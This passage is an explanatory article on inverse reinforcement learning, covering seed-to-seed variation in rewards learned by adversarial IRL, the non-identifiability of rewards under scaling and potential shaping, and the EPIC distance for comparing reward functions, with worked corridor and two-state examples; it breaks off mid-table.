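# How much the rewards learned by deep inverse reinforcement learning vary between training runs

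## What does deep inverse reinforcement learning learn, and what changes from run to run?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Writing down the reward is often the hard part. Most people can drive a car, for example, but very few could write a formula that scores driving correctly. Deep IRL represents the reward function with a neural network, so nobody has to choose the relevant features by hand. Because training a neural network involves many random choices, two runs on the same demonstrations can produce different rewards.

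How much this matters depends on how the reward is used. An engineer who only wants a robot to copy a movement can ignore the reward once the robot moves well, but for a psychologist studying how people decide, the reward is part of the finding. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) fits rewards to the recorded choices of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, to model how people decide and how far ahead they look. If a reward in this kind of work changes with the random numbers used in training, it is a measurement with an unknown error.

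### Rewards, returns and the inverse problem

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of four cells, A, B, C and D, with a charger in D. The robot's *state* is the cell it occupies, and its *actions* are left, right and stay. A *transition* consists of a state, an action and the next state. In this corridor the state and action determine the next state, but in general the next state can be random. The *reward* is a number for each transition, here 1 if the transition starts in D and 0 otherwise. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s.

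The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way, with each reward multiplied by a *discount* γ between 0 and 1 for every step taken before it. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight from A to D and stays there earns a return of 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 7.29. If it idles for one step first, it earns 6.56. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, which in the corridor means walking right to D and staying there.

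IRL is given demonstrations instead of the reward, here "right, right, right, stay", and must find a reward that explains them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this problem ill-posed because infinitely many rewards could explain the same behaviour. One of them is a reward of zero everywhere, which is useless because it makes every behaviour optimal, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) observed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

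Their remedy, on which most deep IRL still rests, is an assumption about how demonstrators behave. Better paths are exponentially more likely:

P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible paths. Two paths with equal reward have equal probability, and a path worth one unit more is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. An occasional bad choice then counts as an improbable event and does not refute the model. That was useful for the data at hand, which came from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and covered 100,000 miles.

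The path formula suits a world without chance. Where outcomes are random it can give a lucky outcome a high probability merely because the outcome pays well. A later version, maximum causal entropy, avoids this by modelling one action at a time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive its policy:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s, with a bonus for acting randomly. V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s,a) over all actions, and it makes the action probabilities add up to one. Q − V is the *advantage* of the action. If Q is two units higher for stepping right from C than for staying there, the robot steps right e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as it stays.

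With this assumption, IRL becomes the problem of fitting a reward that makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. This rules out the all-zero reward, which predicts aimless wandering. Ziebart and colleagues used a weighted sum of 22 road features as the reward. For a reward of this form, the fitting problem is convex when transitions are deterministic, so gradient steps from any starting point lead to an equally good fit. There is no such guarantee when the reward is a neural network. The assumption determines which behaviour follows from a given reward, but it doesn't make the reward unique, because many rewards predict exactly the same behaviour.

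### The adversarial training loop

Fitting a reward by maximum likelihood is expensive, because each change to the reward calls for a new solution of the whole reinforcement-learning problem. Adversarial imitation learning gets around this by training a policy side by side with a *discriminator*, a classifier that separates the policy's transitions from the demonstrator's. The best-known version that returns a reward is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Training begins with random weights in both networks and then cycles through these steps:

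1. Collect rollouts. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program stores the transitions.
2. Update the discriminator. Its output D is the probability that a transition came from the demonstrator. Gradient steps raise D on the demonstrations and lower it on the rollouts.
3. Read off a reward for each transition, log D − log(1 − D). It is positive where the transition looks more like the demonstrator's than the policy's.
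4. Update the policy with a few steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward.
5. Repeat with fresh rollouts.

At the ideal end point the policy behaves like the demonstrator, and the best the discriminator can do is to output one half everywhere.

A plain classifier would leave nothing to read at that end point. AIRL therefore builds the discriminator from parts:

D = exp f / (exp f + π), with f = reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

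Here π is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. The program reads π from the policy, so the discriminator learns only f, and exp f represents the demonstrator's probability. Suppose that in cell C the demonstrator steps right 90% of the time and stays 10% of the time, while the policy does each half the time, and that both reach C equally often. The best discriminator then outputs 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 for stepping right and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 for staying. The formula in step 3 simplifies to f − log π, which is +0.59 for stepping right and −1.61 for staying, so the next policy update favours stepping right. Once the policy also steps right 90% of the time, D is one half for both actions and the training signal is zero. But f is still log 0.9 for stepping right and log 0.1 for staying, so it retains the demonstrator's preference even though the discriminator can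 no longer distinguish the demonstrator from the policy.

Averaged over the policy's own actions, the term −log π is also the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness, so step 4 trains the kind of agent that the maximum-entropy model describes.

At the end point, f gives the advantage of each action, which combines the immediate reward for a step with the effects of everything the step leads to later in this particular corridor. A second network, Φ, assigns a number to each state so that the later consequences can be represented separately. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward is called *potential shaping*, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. For example, let Φ be 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the four cells. The original reward of 1 per step at the charger becomes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the three steps to the right and 0.7 for every step at the charger. The robot now receives some reward before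 it reaches the charger, but the straight walk from A still returns 7.29.

If Φ absorbs all of the shaping, the reward network holds the true reward. Fu and colleagues prove that the network recovers the true reward, up to an added constant, when the transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected, the true reward and the reward network both depend only on the state, and training reaches the global optimum. Gleave and Toyer review the proof and note that AIRL is not guaranteed to reach that optimum in general. If the reward network also receives the action as input, it can absorb shaping itself, so Φ may not remove all of the shaping from the learned reward.

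*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced an older method, GAIL, that runs nearly the same loop with an unrestricted network for D. Ho and Ermon deliberately left out a learned reward because they wanted a policy, and saw little reason to spend computation on a reward from which the policy would still have to be derived. Their objective brings the policy's discounted frequencies of state-action pairs as close as possible to the demonstrator's. (Their D is the probability that a pair came from the policy, so their formulas have the opposite sign to AIRL's.) In cell C, GAIL's discriminator would end at one half for both actions, with no sign of the 90–10 preference. Any pattern in a finished GAIL discriminator comes from incomplete training or from state-action pairs that neither the demonstrator nor the policy visited, so it is a poor source of rewards to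 compare.

### What a seed fixes and what a hyperparameter sets

A *run* is one complete training of the reward and its policy, with one seed and one set of hyperparameters. The *seed* is the number that starts the program's random-number generators. In an AIRL run it fixes:

- the initial weights of the policy, reward and Φ networks;
- the batches of transitions on which each gradient step works;
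- the exploratory actions that the policy draws during rollouts;
- the environment's own randomness, such as starting positions.

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) point out in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, even with a fixed random seed, many operations on graphics processors give slightly different results each time unless the programmer switches to deterministic versions. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even switching may not make every operation deterministic.

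Nagarajan and colleagues gave each source of randomness its own generator and trained agents on the Atari game Breakout in groups of five, varying one source while holding the rest fixed. Varying a single source was enough to change the agents' scores substantially. When they controlled every source, repeated training runs produced identical weights. They suggest that differences grow during training because a small early difference changes what the agent does, and therefore the data it learns from.

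The effect of the random seed can be large enough to mislead. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical hyperparameters but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although only the seeds varied.

Both experiments used a fixed reward and measured the policy's score, so they directly test only the policy half of the adversarial loop. In AIRL, a difference in the policy also affects the reward, because it changes the rollouts used to train the discriminator, and the discriminator supplies the reward that trains the next policy. The learned reward probably varies at least as much as the policies did in those simpler experiments, but they did not test this.

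*Hyperparameters* are settings chosen before training. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) varied more than 50 of them across more than 500,000 trained agents. They included the sizes of the networks, the learning rates of the discriminator and the policy, the discount, the rescaling of observations, the amount of old experience kept for training, and the formula that turns D into a reward. They also included the *regularizer*, a penalty or constraint that keeps the discriminator from fitting the demonstrations too closely.

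Runs that differ only in their seed draw outcomes from the same distribution, while changing a hyperparameter changes that distribution and occasionally the problem being solved. For example, a reward network that receives only the state cannot learn a reward that depends on the action, however long it trains. Disagreement between runs with different settings therefore needs more careful interpretation than disagreement between seeds.

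### Policy scores and reward accuracy

Orsini and colleagues rated every configuration by the return that the trained policy earned under the environment's true reward, which was known and was also used to produce most of their demonstrations. This usual practice measures how well the policy performs the task. It does not measure reward accuracy, which is how closely the learned reward matches the true one.

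A policy can perform well even if the reward it was trained on contains almost no information about the task. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that a constant positive reward for every step before the fall, and zero afterwards, produces seemingly competent hopping. Any learned reward that is positive everywhere can do the same if the program assigns zero value to the end of an episode. Two training runs could therefore learn rewards that have little in common except their sign and still produce policies with similar scores.

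In experiments by Fu and colleagues, the type of reward that gave higher scores in the training environments transferred worse to altered ones. In the training environments, AIRL did better when its reward network received actions as well as states. It scored 1,840 on a simulated running robot, against 892 for the state-only version, and 1,239 against 1,089 on a four-legged "ant". Fu and colleagues then changed the environments and trained new policies on the learned rewards. When they moved the walls of a maze, only the state-only reward led the agent to the goal consistently. When they disabled two of the ant's legs, the state-only reward produced a policy that crawled forward and scored 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for GAIL's original policy. All of these scores are means over five runs, reported without the spread between runs.

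A run can also learn an accurate reward but end with a poor policy, because reinforcement learning can get stuck. Comparing two runs' scores therefore does not show whether their rewards agree.

### Two explanations for the spread

If two runs on the same demonstrations return different rewards, one explanation is *ambiguity*, meaning that the rewards differ in ways the demonstrations cannot distinguish. In the corridor, one run might place all the reward at the charger and another might divide it among the steps to the right, and both would predict the demonstrated walk equally well. The rewards can also differ in states that the demonstrator avoids. If the corridor had a fifth cell to the left of A, the demonstrations would suggest that it was not worth visiting, but would not show how bad it was. Gleave and Toyer note that such differences can change the optimal policy, though perhaps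 only in states that no demonstration reaches.

The other explanation is *optimization noise*, meaning that the runs stopped at solutions of unequal quality or had not converged. For example, one run might stop before its discriminator has adapted to the current policy, and return a reward that explains the walk less well than the other run's.

Some of this noise is to be expected from how the discriminator is trained. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the adversarial loop to language models, warns that a single discriminator update per policy update leaves the discriminator under-trained and its reward noisy. To reduce this, it uses extra discriminator updates, a store of old samples and a cap on extreme rewards. Fu and colleagues describe a related fault in AIRL. The discriminator trains against the current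 policy, so the reward can "forget" the signal it gave to earlier ones. A reward taken from the end of training may then give little signal about mistakes that the policy stopped making long ago but that a new policy starting from scratch will make. They mixed in samples from the previous 20 iterations, but report that this only partly solved the problem.

Ambiguity and optimization noise both make the learned reward depend on the seed, so simply comparing seeds cannot separate them. When many rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, the initial weights and the order of the batches determine which one a run returns. They also determine where a run ends up if training stops before it converges. Longer or better training should reduce optimization noise, but reducing ambiguity requires more informative demonstrations or a restriction on the rewards that the network can express.

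## Which rewards do the demonstrations leave equally good?

Two rewards are *equivalent* if they lead to the same behaviour, and an *equivalence class* is a set of equivalent rewards. At best, demonstrations can identify the class that contains the demonstrator's reward. If two training runs return different rewards from that class, both have done as well as the data allow.

### Scaling and shaping

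Two changes to a reward make no difference to an agent that simply maximizes its return. One is *positive scaling*. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by it too, so the best return stays the best. The other is potential shaping, the addition of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over three steps the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

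Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each occur once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. On a longer trajectory, the factor in front of the last potential shrinks towards zero, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot choose its starting state, so shaping shifts the return of every option by the same amount. In the corridor, Φ(A) was 0, so the return from A stayed at 7.29.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied shaping, which guides a learning agent with extra rewards. They proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than scaling and shaping may alter the optimal policy.

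Adding one constant to every reward is a special case of shaping, with the same Φ in every state. It is harmless only if the agent cannot affect how long an episode lasts. The hopping robot, for example, could learn from a constant reward because its actions affected the length of the episode. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires Φ to be zero in terminal states.

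A *soft-optimal* demonstrator, as described by the maximum-entropy model, does change its behaviour when the reward is scaled. Suppose only the immediate reward matters and the demonstrator takes one action nine times as often as another. If the reward doubles, it will take that action 81 times as often. An observer who knows how random the demonstrator is can therefore infer the scale of the reward as well. This randomness is usually measured by the *temperature* λ, which divides Q − V in the formula for the policy and has so far been 1.

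### What an exactly known policy leaves open

Suppose that endless demonstrations had revealed a soft-optimal policy exactly, at temperature 1, and that the observer also knows the environment and the discount. The policy satisfies log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γE[V(s′)], the discounted expected value of the next state. Putting the two together gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

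The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that any function v of the state can take its place. If r is built from the formula with an arbitrary v, and v is also used as the value of the next state, then Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s). Because the action probabilities add up to one, the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s,a) over the actions is v(s), so v satisfies the equation that defines V. The paper also shows that this equation has only one solution. Therefore v is the value function of the new reward, and π is its soft-optimal policy.

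With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one value v(s) for each state. One of these n degrees of freedom is the harmless one of adding the same constant to every reward. A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so a whole function v(s) is left undetermined.

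A small example shows how different the rewards in a class can look. It has two states, x and y, two actions, stay and switch, and a discount of 0.9. In either state, the demonstrator takes the action that leads to y with probability 0.9.

| State and action | Probability | Reward with v = 0 | Reward with v(x) = 0, v(y) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, switch | 0.9 | −0.105 | −9.105 |
| x, stay | 0.1 | −2.303 | −2.303 |
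| y, stay | 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.895 |
| y, switch | 0.1 | −2.303 | 7.697 |

The entry for staying in y, for example, is −0.105 + 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.895.

In the last column, the highest reward by far is for leaving y, which the demonstrator seldom does. The column still predicts the demonstrator's policy exactly, because leaving earns less than staying once the return is counted. Leaving earns 7.697 and returning earns −9.105, for a discounted total of −0.50. Staying put for the same two steps earns 1.70, which is 2.20 more. With v = 0, the round trip earns −2.40 and staying earns −0.20, so the difference is again 2.20. The probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving is e to the power of 2.20, which is 9.

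The raw correlation between the two columns, counting each row once, is −0.56. If v(y) were −10, it would be +0.75. The raw correlation between two learned rewards can therefore be negative or positive even when both explain the demonstrations equally well, so measures such as the EPIC distance remove shaping before computing a correlation.

AIRL leaves the same freedom. At its ideal end point, f equals log π. The reward is f without the shaping term, so it equals log π(a|s) + Φ(s) − γΦ(s′). In a deterministic environment, this is the formula above with Φ in place of v. If the reward network receives the action as well as the state, every Φ yields an equally good discriminator, so two runs could converge perfectly and still return the different rewards in the table's two columns.

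### What missing data and missing knowledge add

Real demonstrations don't reveal the whole policy, because some states are never visited. Skalse and colleagues consider how much this matters for two kinds of demonstrator. A soft-optimal demonstrator gives every action some probability, so with unlimited data, unvisited states leave only the rewards of unreachable transitions undetermined. A demonstrator who always acts optimally may never enter large parts of the environment, and the rewards there can be almost anything, as long as they don't make a detour there worthwhile.

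An optimal demonstrator also leaves more rewards possible in the states it visits, because its choices show which action is best but not by how much. Cao and colleagues point out that a reward that is positive for the demonstrated action and zero for every other action can explain this behaviour.

The two demonstrators differ less when the number of demonstrations is finite. If a soft-optimal demonstrator can reach a state only by making five unlikely choices in a row, each with probability 0.1, it will get there about once in 100,000 attempts.

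Small samples also cause problems in visited states. Suppose the data contain ten visits to x. There is a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance that the demonstrator switches on all ten. In that case, the maximum-likelihood policy never stays, and its log-probability of staying is minus infinity. The fit keeps improving as the gap between the two actions grows, so the size of the learned gap depends on the regularizer or on when training stops.

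More demonstrations remove some of the ambiguity in the reward, but not all of it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) explains this using the curvature of the fitting objective, which is how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves in a given direction. A few demonstrations are enough to determine the reward along directions of high curvature, but many are needed if the curvature is low. No number of demonstrations can determine it along directions of zero curvature, which are potential shaping and changes to the reward in unreachable states.

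For the other directions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the squared error, weighted by curvature, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many demonstrations. Both papers assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the rate may not hold for a neural network.

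Two runs use the same demonstrations, with the same accidental gaps, so this kind of sampling error shifts their learned rewards away from the true reward in the same direction. It does not make the runs differ by itself, but it contributes to the spread indirectly. Where the objective's curvature is low, runs that stop at almost the same quality of fit can end with quite different rewards.

The observer may also be unsure how the demonstrator chooses actions. An unknown temperature λ is the mildest case. The reward formula then starts with λ log π(a|s), and because v is arbitrary, changing λ only rescales the whole class of rewards. Systematic human error is worse because no temperature describes it.

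An unknown planning horizon makes the reward even harder to identify. The formula gives a fitting reward for every discount γ below 1, so an observer can't tell from a single demonstrator's policy in one environment how far ahead that demonstrator looks. If the observer requires a reward that depends only on the state, the inferred reward depends on the assumed discount. In the two-state example, the gap between the rewards of y and x is 2.44 if the observer assumes γ = 0.9 and 4.39 with γ = 0.5. With more than two states, changing the assumed discount generally changes the pattern of the reward as well as its scale. Kim and colleagues face this problem with their road-crossing data.

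### Equivalent in one environment or in all

All these rewards are equivalent in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but they may not be equivalent elsewhere, which matters when somebody trains a new policy on them. The next table uses the two-state example to compare three of these rewards, all with v(x) = 0. The middle one, with v(y) = 2.44, gives both actions the same reward in each state, −2.30 in x and 0.14 in y. Each entry is the probability that a soft-optimal agent heads for y, or stays there if it is already in y.

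| Situation | v(y) = 0 | v(y) = 2.44 | v(y) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment, γ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Original environment, γ = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Effects of stay and switch exchanged, γ = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | more than 0.99 |

The three rewards are indistinguishable in the environment where the demonstrations were collected. An agent that looks less far ahead mostly avoids y under the third reward, because the penalty for getting there then outweighs the later benefit. If the two actions swap effects, the agent goes to x under the first reward and to y under the other two.

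This is consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues, which covers every environment, because their shaping term depends on the state that the agent actually reaches. If the environment changes, the term changes with it and still cancels. The rewards in the table belong to pairs of a state and an action, so after such a change they still contain the potential of the state to which the action used to lead. Fu and colleagues make this point about IRL in general, and call a reward *disentangled* if it yields the right policy under every set of dynamics in question. They also show that a reward can be disentangled for all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone.

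Giving the reward network the next state as an additional input does not solve the problem, because it creates a new ambiguity wherever outcomes are random. Suppose switching from x reaches y half the time and otherwise fails. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as 5 for both, or as −90 for success and 100 for failure, and only the average affects behaviour. If somebody then repairs the mechanism so that switching always works, the three rewards assign 10, 5 and −90 to the same action. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for every state and action whose outcome probabilities change, a reward that fitted perfectly before the change can have any average value after it.

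Far fewer rewards are equivalent in every environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider state-only rewards and let the actions, the dynamics and the discount all vary. Two such rewards always lead to the same optimal policies only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Amin and Singh regard these differences as a choice of units, like dollars or cents. They attribute any other ambiguity to the experiment, so a better experiment could remove it.

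### What narrows the class

One remedy is to allow only rewards that depend on the state alone. In the two-state example, this leaves a single reward up to a constant, the middle one in the table, because the two actions have the same reward in each state only when v(y) − v(x) = 2.44.

The restriction isn't always enough. Suppose the robot in the corridor had to move at every step. It would then alternate between a cell in the 
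pair A and C and a cell in the pair B and D. Adding 0.9 to the reward in A and C and subtracting 1 in B and D would not change its choices, because with γ = 0.9 the discounted penalty at the next step cancels each bonus.

Fu and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that all states be *linked*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The corridor with the stay action meets this condition because the robot can reach A, B or C from B in one step.

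Cao and colleagues found the linking condition too loose under some interpretations. In an environment with only one action and random outcomes, all states may be linked, but the demonstrator never makes a choice, so its behavior reveals nothing about the reward. Their exact condition is that any function v of the state must be constant if its expected value in the next state doesn't depend on the action taken. For deterministic transitions, this is equivalent to the linking condition. For random transitions, the linking condition is enough if each state offers at least as many genuinely different actions as it has possible successors.

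Fu and colleagues tested the state-only restriction in randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered the true reward when its reward network was state-only, but learned a shaped version when the network also took actions as input. They then drew new transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each learned reward. The policy for the state-only reward was optimal, while the policy for the state-action reward was slightly better than random.

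The test was favourable in that the true reward depended only on the state. When the true reward depends on anything else, there may be no state-only reward that fits the demonstrations. If the demonstrator in the two-state example stayed in y with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, its choices in x would still require a difference of 2.44 between v(y) and v(x), but its choices in y would require 0.45. No state-only reward can meet both requirements, so a state-only network could only fit the choices approximately, and its training runs might agree closely on a wrong reward.

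The alternative is to collect demonstrations under more than one condition. Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators with the same reward but different discounts, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. In the second row of the last table, for example, a demonstrator with γ = 0.5 behaves differently under each of the three rewards. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into a test that a computer can run. The test stacks the two demonstrators' transition matrices, weighted by their discounts, into one large matrix and checks that its rank is 2n − 1 for n states. For two discounts in one environment, this requirement is the same as the one for identifying a state-only reward from a single demonstrator.

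A known deadline can have a similar effect. A demonstrator with ten steps left acts differently from one with two, and Cao and colleagues give conditions under which these differences in behavior identify a reward that does not vary with time.

The theorem is of much practical use only if the two conditions differ enough. If the second demonstrator has γ = 0.5, the observer has to distinguish a probability of 0.90 from one of 0.77 to tell the first reward in the table from the second. About 11 observed choices bring the standard error down to the size of that difference. If the second demonstrator has γ = 0.89, the theorem still holds, but the probabilities are 0.900 and 0.898, and bringing the standard error down to the size of their difference takes more than 18,000 choices.

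The observer must also know the discounts. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) show that if the discounts assumed for several demonstrators are wrong, either no reward fits all the demonstrators or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may be false. The second outcome is worse for anyone comparing runs, because perfect agreement between them would hide the error. Yao and colleagues did find that with more than two demonstrators, only a small set of discounts allowed any fitting reward, so in practice the data often revealed a bad assumption.

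Choosing the environments well can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter with complete freedom over the dynamics needs only a logarithmic number of experiments. Villin and colleagues treat the more realistic case of a fixed list of environments. Their method first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then selects the environments where demonstrations would add the most information. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

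Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments the demonstrations come from. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable if the state includes a variable that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather. A delivery robot that receives a bonus on sunny days will act exactly like one that doesn't, because it can't affect the weather. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features can remove this ambiguity, and identification is easier with fewer features. Deep IRL lacks this protection because it doesn't use chosen features.

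## How is the difference between two learned rewards measured?

A good distance between rewards is zero within an equivalence class and grows as the rewards favour increasingly different behaviour. Plain subtraction doesn't work because it counts scaling and shaping as differences. Researchers have usually compared the scores of policies trained on the learned rewards, but these scores are unreliable for the reasons given in the first section. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a mistake that such scores miss. If a user ranks three destinations A, B, C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A, so the mistake doesn't affect its behaviour until something blocks A.

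Their alternative is the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which measures the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 without training a policy. It is still in use. For example, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) applies it to rewards written by language models, as evidence that later revisions mostly adjust coefficients.

EPIC is a *pseudometric*. The distance between two rewards is the same in either direction, it is zero if they are equivalent, and it is never more than the sum of their distances to a third reward. This last property, the triangle inequality, connects the accuracy of runs with their agreement. Two runs that are each within 0.1 of the true reward are at most 0.2 apart. If two runs are 0.6 apart, at least one of them is 0.3 or more from the true reward, even if the true reward is unknown.

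A small distance between two learned rewards proves less than a large one. Where no true reward is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest looking for clusters among rewards learned with different techniques or data, because a large cluster is more likely to be correct. This is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes, but runs that differ only in their seed share many of the same mistakes.

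### The two steps of EPIC

The first step, *canonicalization*, replaces each reward R with a standard member of its class:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

Inside the brackets, S and S′ are random states, drawn independently of each other, and A is a random action. Let M(s) be the average reward for leaving state s by a random action to a random next state. The formula adds γM(s′) to the reward, then subtracts M(s) and a constant equal to γ times the average of M over all states.

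Shaping cancels out of this formula. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R changes M(s) by −Φ(s) plus a constant. Subtracting M(s) then cancels the −Φ(s) term, and adding γM(s′) cancels the γΦ(s′) term. The remaining constants sum to zero.

The two-state example from the previous section shows the formula at work. Its first reward, with v = 0, has M = −1.204 in both states. The second, with v(y) = 10, has M(x) = −5.704 and M(y) = 4.296, with an average of −0.704. For switching from x, the second reward becomes

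−9.105 + 0.9 × 4.296 + 5.704 + 0.9 × 0.704 = 1.099

The same calculation for the other transitions gives:

| State and action | First reward | Second reward | Both after canonicalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, switch | −0.105 | −9.105 | +1.099 |
| x, stay | −2.303 | −2.303 | −1.099 |
| y, stay | −0.105 | 0.895 | +1.099 |
| y, switch | −2.303 | 7.697 | −1.099 |

What remains is the demonstrator's 9-to-1 preference for the action that leads to y.

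The second step compares the canonical rewards by their Pearson correlation ρ, which ignores positive scaling and added constants. It uses transitions drawn from a *coverage distribution*, a set of transitions with weights. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

In the example, weighting the four possible transitions equally gives a ρ of 1 and a distance of 0, whereas the raw correlation was −0.56.

| Correlation ρ | EPIC distance | Relation between the canonical rewards |
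|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | identical up to scale |
| 0.85 | 0.27 | similar |
| 0 | 0.71 | unrelated |
| −1 | 1 | opposite |

The distance includes a square root because it would otherwise violate the triangle inequality. The square root also stretches the lower end of the scale, so even a correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.07. A distance of 0.5, halfway along the scale, means a correlation of 0.5, which is already poor agreement.

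Gleave and colleagues give an example of two rewards separated by a distance of 0.27. On a grid of nine cells, the first reward is for following a path, and the second adds a steep penalty for falling off a cliff beside it. The two rewards have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds, but when the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for the second reward detours away from the edge. Comparing policies in the slip-free grid would miss this difference.

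### Estimating the distance from samples

A program can compute every average exactly in a small grid, but it has to estimate them for a robot with continuous joint angles. To do this, it draws one batch of transitions from the coverage distribution and a second batch of states and actions for the averages. For each transition in the first batch, it estimates M(s) and M(s′) by averaging the reward over the whole second batch. It can skip the constant in the formula because the constant doesn't affect the correlation.

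The number of reward evaluations grows with the product of the two batch sizes. With 32,768 samples in each batch, about a billion evaluations are needed, but this is manageable because each is one pass through a small network. In a simple task where an agent accelerates along a line, a version with 4,096 samples per batch took 17 seconds to make 25 comparisons, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.023. Training policies on the same rewards would have taken about four hours.

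These intervals cover only the sampling error in the distance between two fixed rewards. Variation between training runs is additional, and measuring it requires more runs.

### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose an agent follows the best policy for reward B, but reward A is what matters. Its *regret* is the return it loses, as measured by A, compared with the best policy for A. Gleave and colleagues prove that

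regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖A‖ × D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖A‖ is the root-mean-square size of reward A, and K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the transitions the two policies make. If either policy makes a transition with probability 0.5 at some time step, and the coverage distribution gives that transition a weight of 0.01, K is at least 50.

The factor of 16 is the product of three factors in the proof. The first is 2, because the EPIC distance is half the root-mean-square difference between the canonical rewards after scaling both to unit size. The second is also 2, because the difference in rewards can affect the return of both policies. The third is up to 4 and comes from undoing the canonicalization and scaling.

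The bound holds for any environment dynamics, as long as K is large enough for the resulting policies. As the distance goes to zero, so does the regret, but at ordinary distances the bound is very loose. In the corridor, with equal weight on all 48 combinations of state, action and next state, K is 48, because a robot parked at the charger repeats a single transition forever. The root-mean-square reward is 0.5, so the bound is 16 × 48 × 0.5 × 10 = 3,840 times the distance. A robot starting in A can lose at most 7.29, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.002.

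No matching lower bound on regret is possible for a distance that ignores the dynamics. If the next state were random regardless of what the agent did, every policy would earn the same return, and even optimizing the opposite reward would cause no regret.

### Why the coverage distribution matters

A distance can only reflect differences on transitions that the coverage distribution includes. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this in a maze where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. Policies trained on Mirage had a mean return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

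| Coverage distribution | EPIC distance from Mirage to the true reward |
|---|---|
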